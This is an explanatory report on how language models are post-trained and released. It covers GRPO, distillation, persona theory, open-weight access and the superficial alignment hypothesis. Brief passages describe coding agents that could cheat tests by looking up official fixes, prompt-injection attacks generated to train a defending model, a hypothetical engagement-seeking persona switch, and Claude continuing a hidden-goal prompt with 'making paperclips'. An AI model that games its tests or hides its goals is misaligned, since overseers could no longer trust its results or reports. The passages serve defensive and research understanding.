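Suppose the starting model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, and the curt answer earns a reward of 0 and the helpful one a reward of 1. If β is 0.5, the best trade-off raises the helpful answer to 45%. If β is 0.25, it rises to 86%. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero however high its reward, so under this objective RL reweights what the starting model could already produce. Real networks almost never assign exactly zero, which leaves open whether RL can add new abilities.

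SFT and RL also affect the variety of a model's answers differently. Javanmard and colleagues explain that SFT spreads probability over all the kinds of answer in its examples, while RL concentrates it on the highest-scoring ones.

### Rewarding answers that software can check

In mathematics and coding, a program can often score an answer by comparing it with the known result or running the code against tests. DeepSeek and Nvidia use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that has the model answer each prompt several times and compares the answers with one another.

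Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model answers four times. Each answer's advantage measures how far its reward is above or below the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 398 | 0 | −1 |
| 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 398 | 0 | −1 |

The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. To keep the update simple, treat each answer as a single token, and suppose that the network gave 408 and 398 a probability of 0.5 each. It computes those probabilities from an internal score for each option, and both scores start at 0. Raising the score of 408 increases the log probability of 408 at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of 398 at the same rate. The average push on 408's score over the four answers is therefore

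¼ × [2 × (+1) × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) × (−0.5)] = 0.5

The push on 398's score is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, 408's score moves to 0.1 and 398's to −0.1, which raises the probability of 408 from 50% to 55%.

Training may reuse the same four answers for several updates, so GRPO limits how far they can move the model. For each token, it maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, there is nothing more to gain once 408 reaches 60% and 398 falls to 40%. Many versions also subtract the KL penalty, which has no effect on the very first update because the model has not yet drifted.

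If only one of the four answers had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each wrong answer's −0.58, so a rare success gets a stronger push. If all four had been right or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them. This fits Javanmard and colleagues' finding that RL needs plenty of problems that are not too hard for the model, although their theory replaces the sampling in real RL with a simpler calculation.

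Answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and in basic GRPO every token in an answer gets the same advantage. A muddled step in a correct solution is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. When training its software-engineering model, Nvidia partly corrected for this by penalising the specific tokens of badly formed tool calls.

A checker can also reward cheating. Nvidia's coding tasks came from real software projects whose later history contained the official fix, so an agent could have passed the tests by looking it up. Nvidia deleted that history from each copy and blocked the commands that would have downloaded it again. DeepSeek faced a less obvious distortion because its computing cluster sometimes interrupts an answer halfway. Restarting from scratch would have favoured short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. *DeepSeek-V4*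 describes saving each token as the model produces it, so that an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped.

### Learning from a teacher model

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from another (the teacher). In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to copy them through SFT. Nvidia trained its model this way on examples from other companies' models. Microsoft refused to do this for its own reasoning model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* argues that a student remains tied to its teacher's design choices and is therefore harder to steer in real use. Microsoft sells its model partly on this claim and offers no direct comparison to support it, but the concern about provenance is reasonable because a developer who trains on another company's outputs may copy habits that nobody has documented.

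A newer form, on-policy distillation, has the student write the answer and the teacher assess every token of it. In Nvidia's version, the signal for each token is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the signal is +0.59, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.1, the signal is −1.61. A teacher provides a number for each token, while a checker that marks only the final result provides one for the whole answer. The student is also working from its own text, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it makes, which might never appear in a set of perfect examples.

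### DeepSeek-V4 from base model to release

DeepSeek used all of these methods except conventional RLHF. It first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. Each specialist started from the base model and was trained with SFT on examples from its own area, then with RL using GRPO. DeepSeek also trained different specialists for different amounts of reasoning by varying the penalty for long answers and the amount of context allowed. As a result, the finished model offers a quick mode and two slower, more thorough ones.

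Many tasks, such as writing a good report, have no answer that a program can check. For these, DeepSeek wrote scoring guides, or rubrics, and had the model itself judge the answers. RL trained the model to judge as well as write. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this gave robust scores with few human annotations. The risk is that a model that misses a flaw when writing may also miss it when judging.

DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The merged model wrote answers, and training minimised

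L = Σᵢ wᵢ × D_KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ stands for the probabilities of specialist i and wᵢ for its weight in the total, usually set by its importance. On a mathematics problem, the student learns mainly from the mathematics specialist. The previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had gone through a stage of RL on mixed tasks instead, and DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely. Its researchers write that distillation largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixed RL or from combining the specialists' weights directly.

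Computing this loss takes less compute if only the token the student chose is used. DeepSeek found that this shortcut made the updates noisy and often destabilised training, so it compared the probabilities of all 128,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary at every position. Storing that many numbers for every teacher would have been impractical, so DeepSeek stored the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recalculated the probabilities when it needed them.

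Nvidia trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* in a slightly different order, with general SFT followed by RL on all kinds of task together, using 16 answers per prompt. There were so many kinds of task that each supplied only a few examples per batch, so Nvidia also trained more than ten specialist teachers and distilled them into the main model in two rounds. Some second-round teachers started from the model produced by the first round. One teacher specialised in resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a CV or a support ticket. To train it, Nvidia had an attacking model rewrite each hidden instruction until it fooled a defending model, and kept only the attacks that worked.

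Microsoft trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for agentic coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning began without any examples of written-out reasoning. The model learned to write out its reasoning from feedback on its own attempts.

### One character out of many

SFT uses a tiny fraction as much text as pretraining, yet it produces a recognisable character with steady manners and preferences. One explanation is that post-training builds this character from what the network learned in pretraining. Writers on AI safety had developed this idea by 2022. They described a network trained to predict text as a kind of simulator. Given one prompt, it produces a character who plans and pursues a goal, and given another, a character with the opposite goal, but the network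 itself has neither goal.

Marks and colleagues call their version the persona selection model. On this view, pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about who the Assistant is. A rude example response teaches the network that the Assistant is the sort of character who would be rude, which can affect its behaviour in unrelated situations.

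*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. It describes the Assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, so the Assistant need not resemble any single person in the data. Its values come from those fragments too, and may include some the developer never intended.

Several experiments support the account:

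- **Descriptions can change behaviour.** Researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it did so in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers. Marks and colleagues read this as the network learning a fact about a character and then playing the character accordingly.
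- **Traits appear before post-training.** Anthropic has identified "persona vectors", patterns of activity inside a network that control traits such as flattery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four of them through saved checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They appeared early in pretraining and stayed stable.
- **So do emotions.** *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained simple detectors to find emotional content in a network's internal activity, and they worked equally well on base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training had rearranged the patterns but had not created them.
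- **Assistants borrow from fiction.** When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example in stories of AI takeover. Nothing in its post-training is likely to have rewarded that goal.

Marks and colleagues point out that patterns carried over from pretraining may be easier to find inside the network than those that post-training creates, so researchers could be overestimating how much carries over. The account is also hard to refute. Assistants sometimes make mistakes no human would, such as insisting that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. On this account, the network is trying to play a competent character and failing. That may well be right, but almost any strange behaviour could be explained in the same way.

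A deeper disagreement is over whether the Assistant character explains everything the model does. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent pretending to be the Assistant. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. A model trained to keep users talking could learn to change personality whenever a user loses interest, and would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

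One of Anthropic's experiments is hard to reconcile with the strictest operating-system view. The researchers wrote a user message in which a coin toss would decide Claude Sonnet 4.5's task, with heads leading to a dice problem and tails to a plan to poison a city's water. They stopped the message before the result and let the model finish it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, the post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the base model usually put the odds near even. If post-training had only refined a character who speaks in the assistant's turns, it should not have changed how the model predicts a coin toss in the user's turn.

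Heavier RL could weaken the account further. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through RL alone, so the pursuit of goals doesn't have to come from imitating people. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account will hold if post-training becomes much longer, but they saw no sign of it failing in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls the account incomplete even for current models and a risky basis for making superintelligent ones safe. That objection is compatible with the experiments above, because the account can be a good guide to how today's assistants generalise and still be too weak to guarantee how a far more heavily trained system will behave.

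### Assistant data before post-training

If the Assistant's character comes partly from pretraining, developers can try to shape it there. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems to the training data, and more descriptions of well-behaved AI led to better-behaved assistants. Detailed material on how an AI should act in specific high-stakes situations worked well, but 5,219 works of fiction with good AI characters written into them (about 880 million tokens) did not. The successful documents covered the same kinds of situation as the tests, which may explain part of the difference.

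Nvidia's pretraining data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* included SFT-style examples on code, science and general subjects, as well as multiple-choice questions about moral situations. For some of the moral questions, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote out the steps to the answer. Nvidia also generated questions in the style of well-known tests. In a trial on an earlier base checkpoint, adding them raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. The Nemotron 3 Ultra base model had therefore been trained to answer questions before post-training began, partly on moral reasoning written by another company's finished model.

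Much of this happens in mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses selected data. Microsoft AI trained its model on 30 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on another 3.55 trillion with more science, mathematics and code. It said the purpose was to build a foundation for RL. *MidTool* (2026), a project on training models to use tools, uses a mixture of 42% web material, 26% code, 23% PDF documents and 9% records of agents at work. These records look like chat transcripts but are in plain text, without the special markers that separate turns in a finished assistant.

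Mid-training doesn't always have a clear starting point. The US company Arcee AI, for example, moved its Trinity models towards mathematics, science and code in three phases of a single run. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the project also generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining data, of which about 6.5 trillion were web text that a model had rephrased. So even the "web" part of a modern base model's training data may be largely text written by another model.

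### Do the stage names still mean anything?

Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee, argues in a talk written up as AI Engineer's *The Base Model is Dead* (2026) that the name of a training stage no longer indicates what the model learned in it. He says conversations, agent records and long documents can now appear at any stage. He would instead divide training by method, into learning from supplied text and learning by RL. He thinks a base model used to be a broad summary of human knowledge and is becoming a collection of skills for RL to combine.

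He also has a technical reason for introducing assistant data early. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router learns during pretraining to distribute the text it sees among the experts. If post-training text looks very different, the router may overload a few experts and leave the rest underused.

Singh supports his argument with figures on data and computing power, which hold up unevenly:

| Singh's figure | How it compares with other evidence |
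|---|---|
| Web text made up about 85% of GPT-3's training mixture | Correct if Wikipedia counts as web text: Common Crawl had a weight of 60%, pages linked from Reddit 22% and Wikipedia 3% |
| Web text made up 15% of MAI-Thinking-1's | Doubtful as a like-for-like comparison: Microsoft AI writes that a large portion of its data comes from the web |
| MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining excluded AI-written text | Confirmed as a policy: Microsoft added none and tried to remove what it found in its sources |
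| Xiaomi's MiMo model used about as much computing power after pretraining as in it | Rests on an interview with the head of the laboratory |
| Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 used more on RL than on supervised learning | Unconfirmed: Cursor's public description combines RL with other additional training |

The 15% figure probably covers only general web pages. Microsoft sorts its web data into several streams, including science and code. A page about algebra may count as science in its mixture but would have been ordinary web text in GPT-3's. Comparing the two percentages therefore exaggerates the real shift towards technical material.

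The claims about computing power are harder to judge because a developer who reports equal computing power may mean equal operations or equal chip time. Pretraining takes about 6 operations per active parameter for each token. RL takes about 8, because the model has to write the token before training on it. For RL to match the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in operations, the model would have had to write and learn from about 25 trillion tokens. But writing one token at a time uses chips inefficiently, so RL could take as much chip time as pretraining with far fewer operations.

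Even if Singh is right about the data, there is a good case for keeping the names. His two methods group SFT with pretraining because both learn from supplied text, which makes sense mathematically but hides a difference in purpose. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting any writer in its data, while SFT rewards it for writing as one particular assistant. Microsoft AI's researchers draw the line in the same place, writing that pretraining and mid-training gave their model broad knowledge but "do not specify how the model should behave". The coin-toss experiment shows such a difference in practice, because the finished Claude model preferred harmless tasks and its base model did not.

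The names also identify checkpoints that people can download. Nvidia has released both the base and the post-trained weights of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. The base version was trained on SFT-style examples and moral questions, and may answer a simple request politely. But its training did not include the safety examples in SFT, the RL on safety or the distillation from the prompt-injection specialist, so a business that builds on it would have to supply that training itself.

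## The main model families and what their developers release

Few developers of large models release as much as Nvidia. Some only sell access to a model that runs on their own computers. Others publish the weights of the finished assistant but not the base model, and a handful of research groups also publish their data, code and training logs. The level of access determines what a business can build and what a researcher can check. Access can also vary within one company. Meta, for example, sells its newest model as a service and offers the weights of an older one for download.

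### Access through a service

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are available only as services. Customers send text to the company's servers through an app or a programming interface (API) and receive the model's output. The companies do not release the weights or disclose the number of parameters. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a clinic's assistant reads 3,000 tokens of instructions, notes and messages and writes a 200-token reply, the exchange costs about 3.2 cents.

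Meta used to be the best-known exception among the large American companies, because anyone could download its Llama models. *Life After Llama*, a news analysis, describes how the company then launched Muse Spark as a closed alternative. Meta offers its newest flagship through an API and a coding product, with no weights to download (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes many open-weight models, also released Qwen4-Max without downloadable weights in November.

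Some companies with closed flagship models also release open ones. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their developers disclose, includes OpenAI's GPT OSS and Google's Gemma. It lists a pretrained checkpoint as the base model for Gemma 3 but lists the base model for GPT OSS as "unspecified".

With access to a service, a downstream developer can write instructions, supply documents and connect tools. Some companies also offer limited fine-tuning. For research, this is restrictive. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, compared 258 papers that needed a model's weights with 137 that used closed models. They sorted the work into eight kinds:

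| Kind of research use | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|
| Prompting, meaning any study of inputs and outputs | No |
| Fine-tuning | Mostly |
| Examining the model's internal activity | Mostly |
| Continued pretraining on new data | Yes |
| Compressing the model | Yes |
| Combining it with other models | Yes |
| Modifying its components | Yes |
| Measuring how it runs on particular hardware | Yes |

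Researchers with closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. They also depended on the developer to keep each model available, because nobody outside the company can repeat experiments on a retired version. The sample came from well-cited papers from 2019 to 2024, so it is better evidence of which uses exist than of how common each one is today.

### Post-trained weights

Three days after announcing Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a context of a million tokens. The licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use.

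Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta launched in August. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, explains that the company gave the open version more safety post-training so that it would resist misuse without external filters. Anthropic can put classifiers between Fable and the public, but Meta can't make someone who downloads a model run a classifier, so any protection it wants to include has to be in the weights. The extra training also gave the open version different weights from the original, so a safety test of one is only indirect evidence about the other.

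Meta's announcement links to one post-trained model and mentions no base checkpoint. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open and the newer Muse Spark 1.3 share the same base model. If Meta published that base, outsiders could compare two courses of post-training that began from the same weights. Currently they can fine-tune Muse Spark Open or train it further with RL, but they have to start from a model that already has Meta's assistant behaviour.

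Running a model of this size is a separate problem from downloading it. The memory needed just to hold the weights is

bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8

At 16 bits per weight, Muse Spark Open takes up about 1.6 terabytes. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple Mac Studios, which together have about one terabyte of memory, so the weights must be compressed. At 8 bits each, they would take up 816 gigabytes. All of them have to be in memory because the router may send a token to any expert, but the computer reads only the 42 gigabytes of active weights for each token. Meta quotes a speed of 1.2 terabytes per second for one machine, so reading the active weights takes 35 milliseconds. This allows at most about 29 tokens per second if the two machines take turns. Reading all 816 gigabytes for each token would reduce the limit to between one and two tokens per second.

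Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is more than three times as large. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. The weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 at 4 bits, so even the 4-bit version is too big for the two Macs. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, labels the model "conversational" and lists the company's own licence.

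问舟 reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from the earlier Kimi K3 by replacing some of its attention layers and applying RL across hundreds of subject areas. Both models are open-weight, so outsiders can compare them. But if Kimi K3's public weights are those of a finished assistant, the comparison would show only the effect of the new layers and additional RL, not how Moonshot first turned a base model into an assistant.

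Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral spent three more weeks on RL between the preview and the release of the weights. In that time, the model's score on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. The release consists of the finished model and a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits and runs on four of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Stanciuc does not mention a base checkpoint.

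### Base weights as well

Meta, Mistral and Moonshot all have older models with a public base checkpoint, but the releases of their newer flagships seem to include only the post-trained one. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares Nvidia's own base model with "publicly available base models", including Mistral Large 3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Meta published base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1, and the *Muse Spark 1.3* page on its developer site still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4. Any of the three developers could still release the base checkpoint for its newer flagship later.

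None of the three announcements gives a reason. One possible reason is safety. A base model does not reliably refuse harmful requests, so a company that puts extra safety training into its open weights would partly undo that work by also publishing the version without it. Commercial caution is just as plausible, since a good base model would also give competitors a head start.

DeepSeek has probably released the base models of V4. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* links to a public collection of "model checkpoints" without specifying which ones, but DeepSeek tested base versions of both V4-Pro and V4-Flash, and Nvidia lists the base model of the earlier V3.2 as public. V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, has since been succeeded by V4.1-Flash.

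Nvidia released the base and post-trained models, a 4-bit version, and the reward model used in RLHF. Developers rarely publish reward models, which researchers can use to compare pairs of answers and see which one the training would have favoured. Nvidia also released training data, its training recipes, and the environments in which the model practised tasks during RL. All four sets of weights are final versions, so researchers can't use them to find out when in pretraining an ability appeared.

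"Base model" also has a looser meaning, which can mislead anyone looking for a raw checkpoint. The European Open Source AI Index uses the term for whatever model a developer started from. For Skywork-OR1, a Chinese reasoning model, it lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a finished model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the output of its own R1. At least three companies therefore contributed to Skywork-OR1's weights.

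### Data, code and training logs

Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, publishes the Olmo family along with the material needed to study how the models developed. In November, it added Olmicro, five small models ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They share an architecture and a training recipe, so differences between them are easier to attribute to size. Ai2 saved checkpoints throughout training and released them with its code, logs and test results. A researcher can find the point at which a model learned to do something, go back to a checkpoint from just before it, and continue training with different data to see whether the ability still appears. The study that traced persona vectors through pretraining used similar checkpoints from Olmo 3.

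Prelude 9B, from the consortium OpenEuroLLM, is among the most fully documented recent releases. OpenEuroLLM trained it on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, using 1,024 graphics processors and about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages. English, mathematics and code made up 80% of the text, and the other languages made up the rest. The network closely follows the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3, but the consortium built its own tokenizer for European languages, with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary can keep more words from these languages whole, where an English-centred one would split them into fragments.

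Training Prelude took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. That is close to the compute used for Chinchilla in 2022 and about an eighteenth of that used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At 16 bits per parameter, Prelude's weights take up 18 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card.

The release includes the base model, intermediate checkpoints, data, configuration, code, logs and evaluation results, all under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use and modification. It also includes checkpoints from before and after annealing, the last phase of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls. Someone could take the earlier checkpoint and run the annealing phase on a specialised collection of text instead, such as medical records in Finnish.

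At the announcement, OpenEuroLLM had not finished an assistant version and was still preparing the annealing data, used in the last phase of training, for publication. This data matters more than its share of the tokens would suggest, as Nvidia's experiment with legal datasets showed. Without it, a researcher who can inspect everything else may still miss the cause of a particular skill.

Miller and colleagues use "open source" only for models with public weights and code, adequately documented training data and a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share them. Prelude meets this definition, but Muse Spark Open does not. Companies often call both kinds of model open source.

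### The families side by side

The table gives total parameters first and active parameters second where the model is a mixture of experts.

| Current model | Developer | Parameters | Training data | What outsiders can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Not given | Not given | Service only |
| Gemini 4 | Google | Not given | Not given | Service only |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Not given | Kinds of source only | Service only |
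| Muse Wonder | Meta | Not given | Not given | Service only |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Not given | Not given | Service only |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion / 42 billion | Not given | Post-trained weights; no base in the announcement |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Not given | Post-trained weights; no sign of a base |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1 trillion / 52 billion | Not given | Post-trained weights; no sign of a base |
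| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 33 trillion tokens | Post-trained weights; probably the base |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 17 billion active | About 22 trillion tokens | Base and post-trained weights |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 550 billion / 55 billion | 20 trillion tokens | Base and post-trained weights, reward model, data, recipes |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 32 billion (largest) | Public | Weights, checkpoints, data, code |
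| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM | 9 billion | About 10 trillion tokens | Base weights, checkpoints, code, logs, most of the data |

Meta also released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August, with 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. Its model card, which appears in *Optime 30B*, a download page from the third party arpecious, describes Glimmer as distilled from Muse Spark. Anyone who downloads Glimmer therefore gets weights trained on a larger model's output, but not that model's base or training data.

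### Why researchers want the base checkpoint

A finished model might suggest a specialist more readily to patients with English names than to patients with Somali ones. The bias may come from the web text used in pretraining, or from the people and models that judged its answers later. A researcher who has only the post-trained weights can measure the bias but can't easily tell where it came from. A researcher who also has the base model can test both models on the same cases, using a few sample conversations to get the base model to answer. If both show the same bias, pretraining is the likely source. If only the finished model does, the researcher has reason to suspect post-training.

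Several findings about the Assistant character depended on having both the base and post-trained versions of a model. Researchers could strengthen the assistant-like pattern in the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 because Google and Meta had published them. The coin-toss experiment needed a base version of Claude, which only Anthropic can grant access to.

Companies also make claims about their base models that outsiders can't test. Meta says Muse Wonder Full does better on unfamiliar tasks than its predecessor's results would predict, and credits a larger, stronger base model. That may be correct, but Meta also changed its reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't separate the two causes because they have neither base checkpoint.

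Developers now mix assistant-style text into pretraining, which makes comparisons of a model before and after post-training harder to interpret. Nvidia's published data lets researchers investigate how this text affects Nemotron. If a base model is released without its training data, a researcher who finds a trait in it can't be sure that the trait came from ordinary human writing.

Most businesses are better off with the finished model, but some may want the base model. A publisher building a tool to continue novels, for example, may find that a finished assistant keeps analysing the story instead of writing it. Starting from the base model avoids having to train that habit away, but the publisher then has to provide any safety training itself.

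In practice, a model's size limits how closely outside researchers can study it. Most of the models in the study by Miller and colleagues had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to fit on one graphics processor or a small cluster. A university laboratory can examine every layer of Prelude or Olmo. To use Kimi K3.1 Pro, it may have to rent access from a hosting company, and unless the host allows more, it can only prompt the model, much as it would a closed one. But the weights remain available if the host or Moonshot withdraws the service, which is an advantage over a closed model.

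### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The gap between open-weight and closed models indicates roughly how long a new ability stays behind a company's filters before anyone can download a model that has it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it in days, using the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For an open-weight model on a given date,

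lag = that date − the first day a public closed model had reached the same score

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models. Its score was 337, and the first closed model to get that far, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind Claude Fable 5. Ergo's weights came out on December 1, and it replaced Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, at least on this index.

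The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it reached 93 without any change in the model. The lag at launch is a fairer way to compare releases. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. It did not steadily narrow or widen across these releases.

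A difference in days can also exaggerate a difference in ability. The best score among closed models rises in steps, whenever a company releases a stronger model. Kimi and Ergo are 14 points apart on the index but 84 days apart in lag, because their scores fall on different steps. That 14-point gap is less than half the 31 points by which Kimi trails the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368. The method also counts only public models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case the lag behind the best existing models is longer.

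Kimi's standing varies widely across other tests. 问舟 lists it at 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 57.9, and just short of Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. On that evidence there is hardly a gap. But Kimi came only 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models by what happens when people use agents for their own work. Its rank is based on more than 17,500 sessions and on signs such as whether users confirmed that a task was finished, complained or had to correct the agent. Kimi was the highest-placed open-weight model, behind twelve closed ones.

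The Terminal-Bench scores for the closed models include their fallbacks, so they measure each product with its safeguards on, while Kimi's score measures one set of weights. Fable's filters could therefore account for part of Kimi's lead over Fable.

DeepSeek's assessment of its own model varies by subject in the same way. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. V4-Pro was behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests but ahead of it on academic tests with very long documents.

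Training aimed at popular tests can make the gap look smaller than it is. Meta points out that two models with similar benchmark scores often differ in how well they handle unfamiliar tasks. An index of known tests will miss some of that difference, and Kimi's lower place on Agent Arena is consistent with this. Three to six months is a reasonable estimate of the overall lag at the end of 2026, but a poor guide to the lag in any particular ability, including dangerous ones.

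## How much of a model's ability comes from pretraining

A base model such as Prelude 9B has been through pretraining but not the later stages. How much it lacks depends on what post-training does. If post-training mainly brings out abilities the network already has, a small amount of it may turn the base model into a capable assistant, and a test of the base model will underestimate those abilities. If post-training creates abilities, anyone who downloads the base model has to add them through further training. There is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of the ability for ordinary tasks, but researchers disagree more about difficult reasoning.

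### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the first view comes from *LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. "Alignment" here means post-training in general, whether or not it makes the model safer.

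In one supervised fine-tuning (SFT) experiment, 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. That is too few to teach a network chemistry, law and French, so the model must have learned most of what it knew about them during pretraining. Other researchers found that they could adapt a model by training an add-on with less than 1% as many parameters as the model, or just by writing a careful prompt.

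Critics replied that a few examples rarely bring out a model's best performance. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) pointed to many tasks on which scores kept rising with much more post-training. They argued that if pretraining had supplied all of the ability, a little post-training should have been enough to bring it out.

Both sets of results can be correct, because 1,000 examples may produce a good assistant and 100,000 a better one. The disagreement was largely about what "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" meant, terms that Zhou and colleagues had not defined precisely.

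### Measuring what has to be added

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a measurement. They define the complexity of a task as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

T is the task, P is a program and δ is the target score. A second quantity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can also use a model's weights, θ, which don't count towards its length. The difference between the two quantities is the information the model contains about the task.

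A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic, but if it can use a pretrained model, it may need little more than a prompt. The hypothesis is then that pretrained models make short programs sufficient for many otherwise complex tasks. The critics' results fit this version too, because a short program might reach 75% while 95% requires a much longer one.

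No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the best score at each length. Some programs contained a prompt, others a set of training examples, and others the weights of an add-on. The researchers used the model itself to compress the text in these programs. A token to which the model gives a probability of one quarter takes 2 bits to store, which equals its pretraining loss measured in bits, so text that the model predicts well takes little space.

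Before any adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and the largest programs did not do substantially better. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version.

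The best score that any program reached with Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%.

To reach those scores, the pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for following instructions. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect on the scores. Post-training had therefore made the required program hundreds of times shorter.

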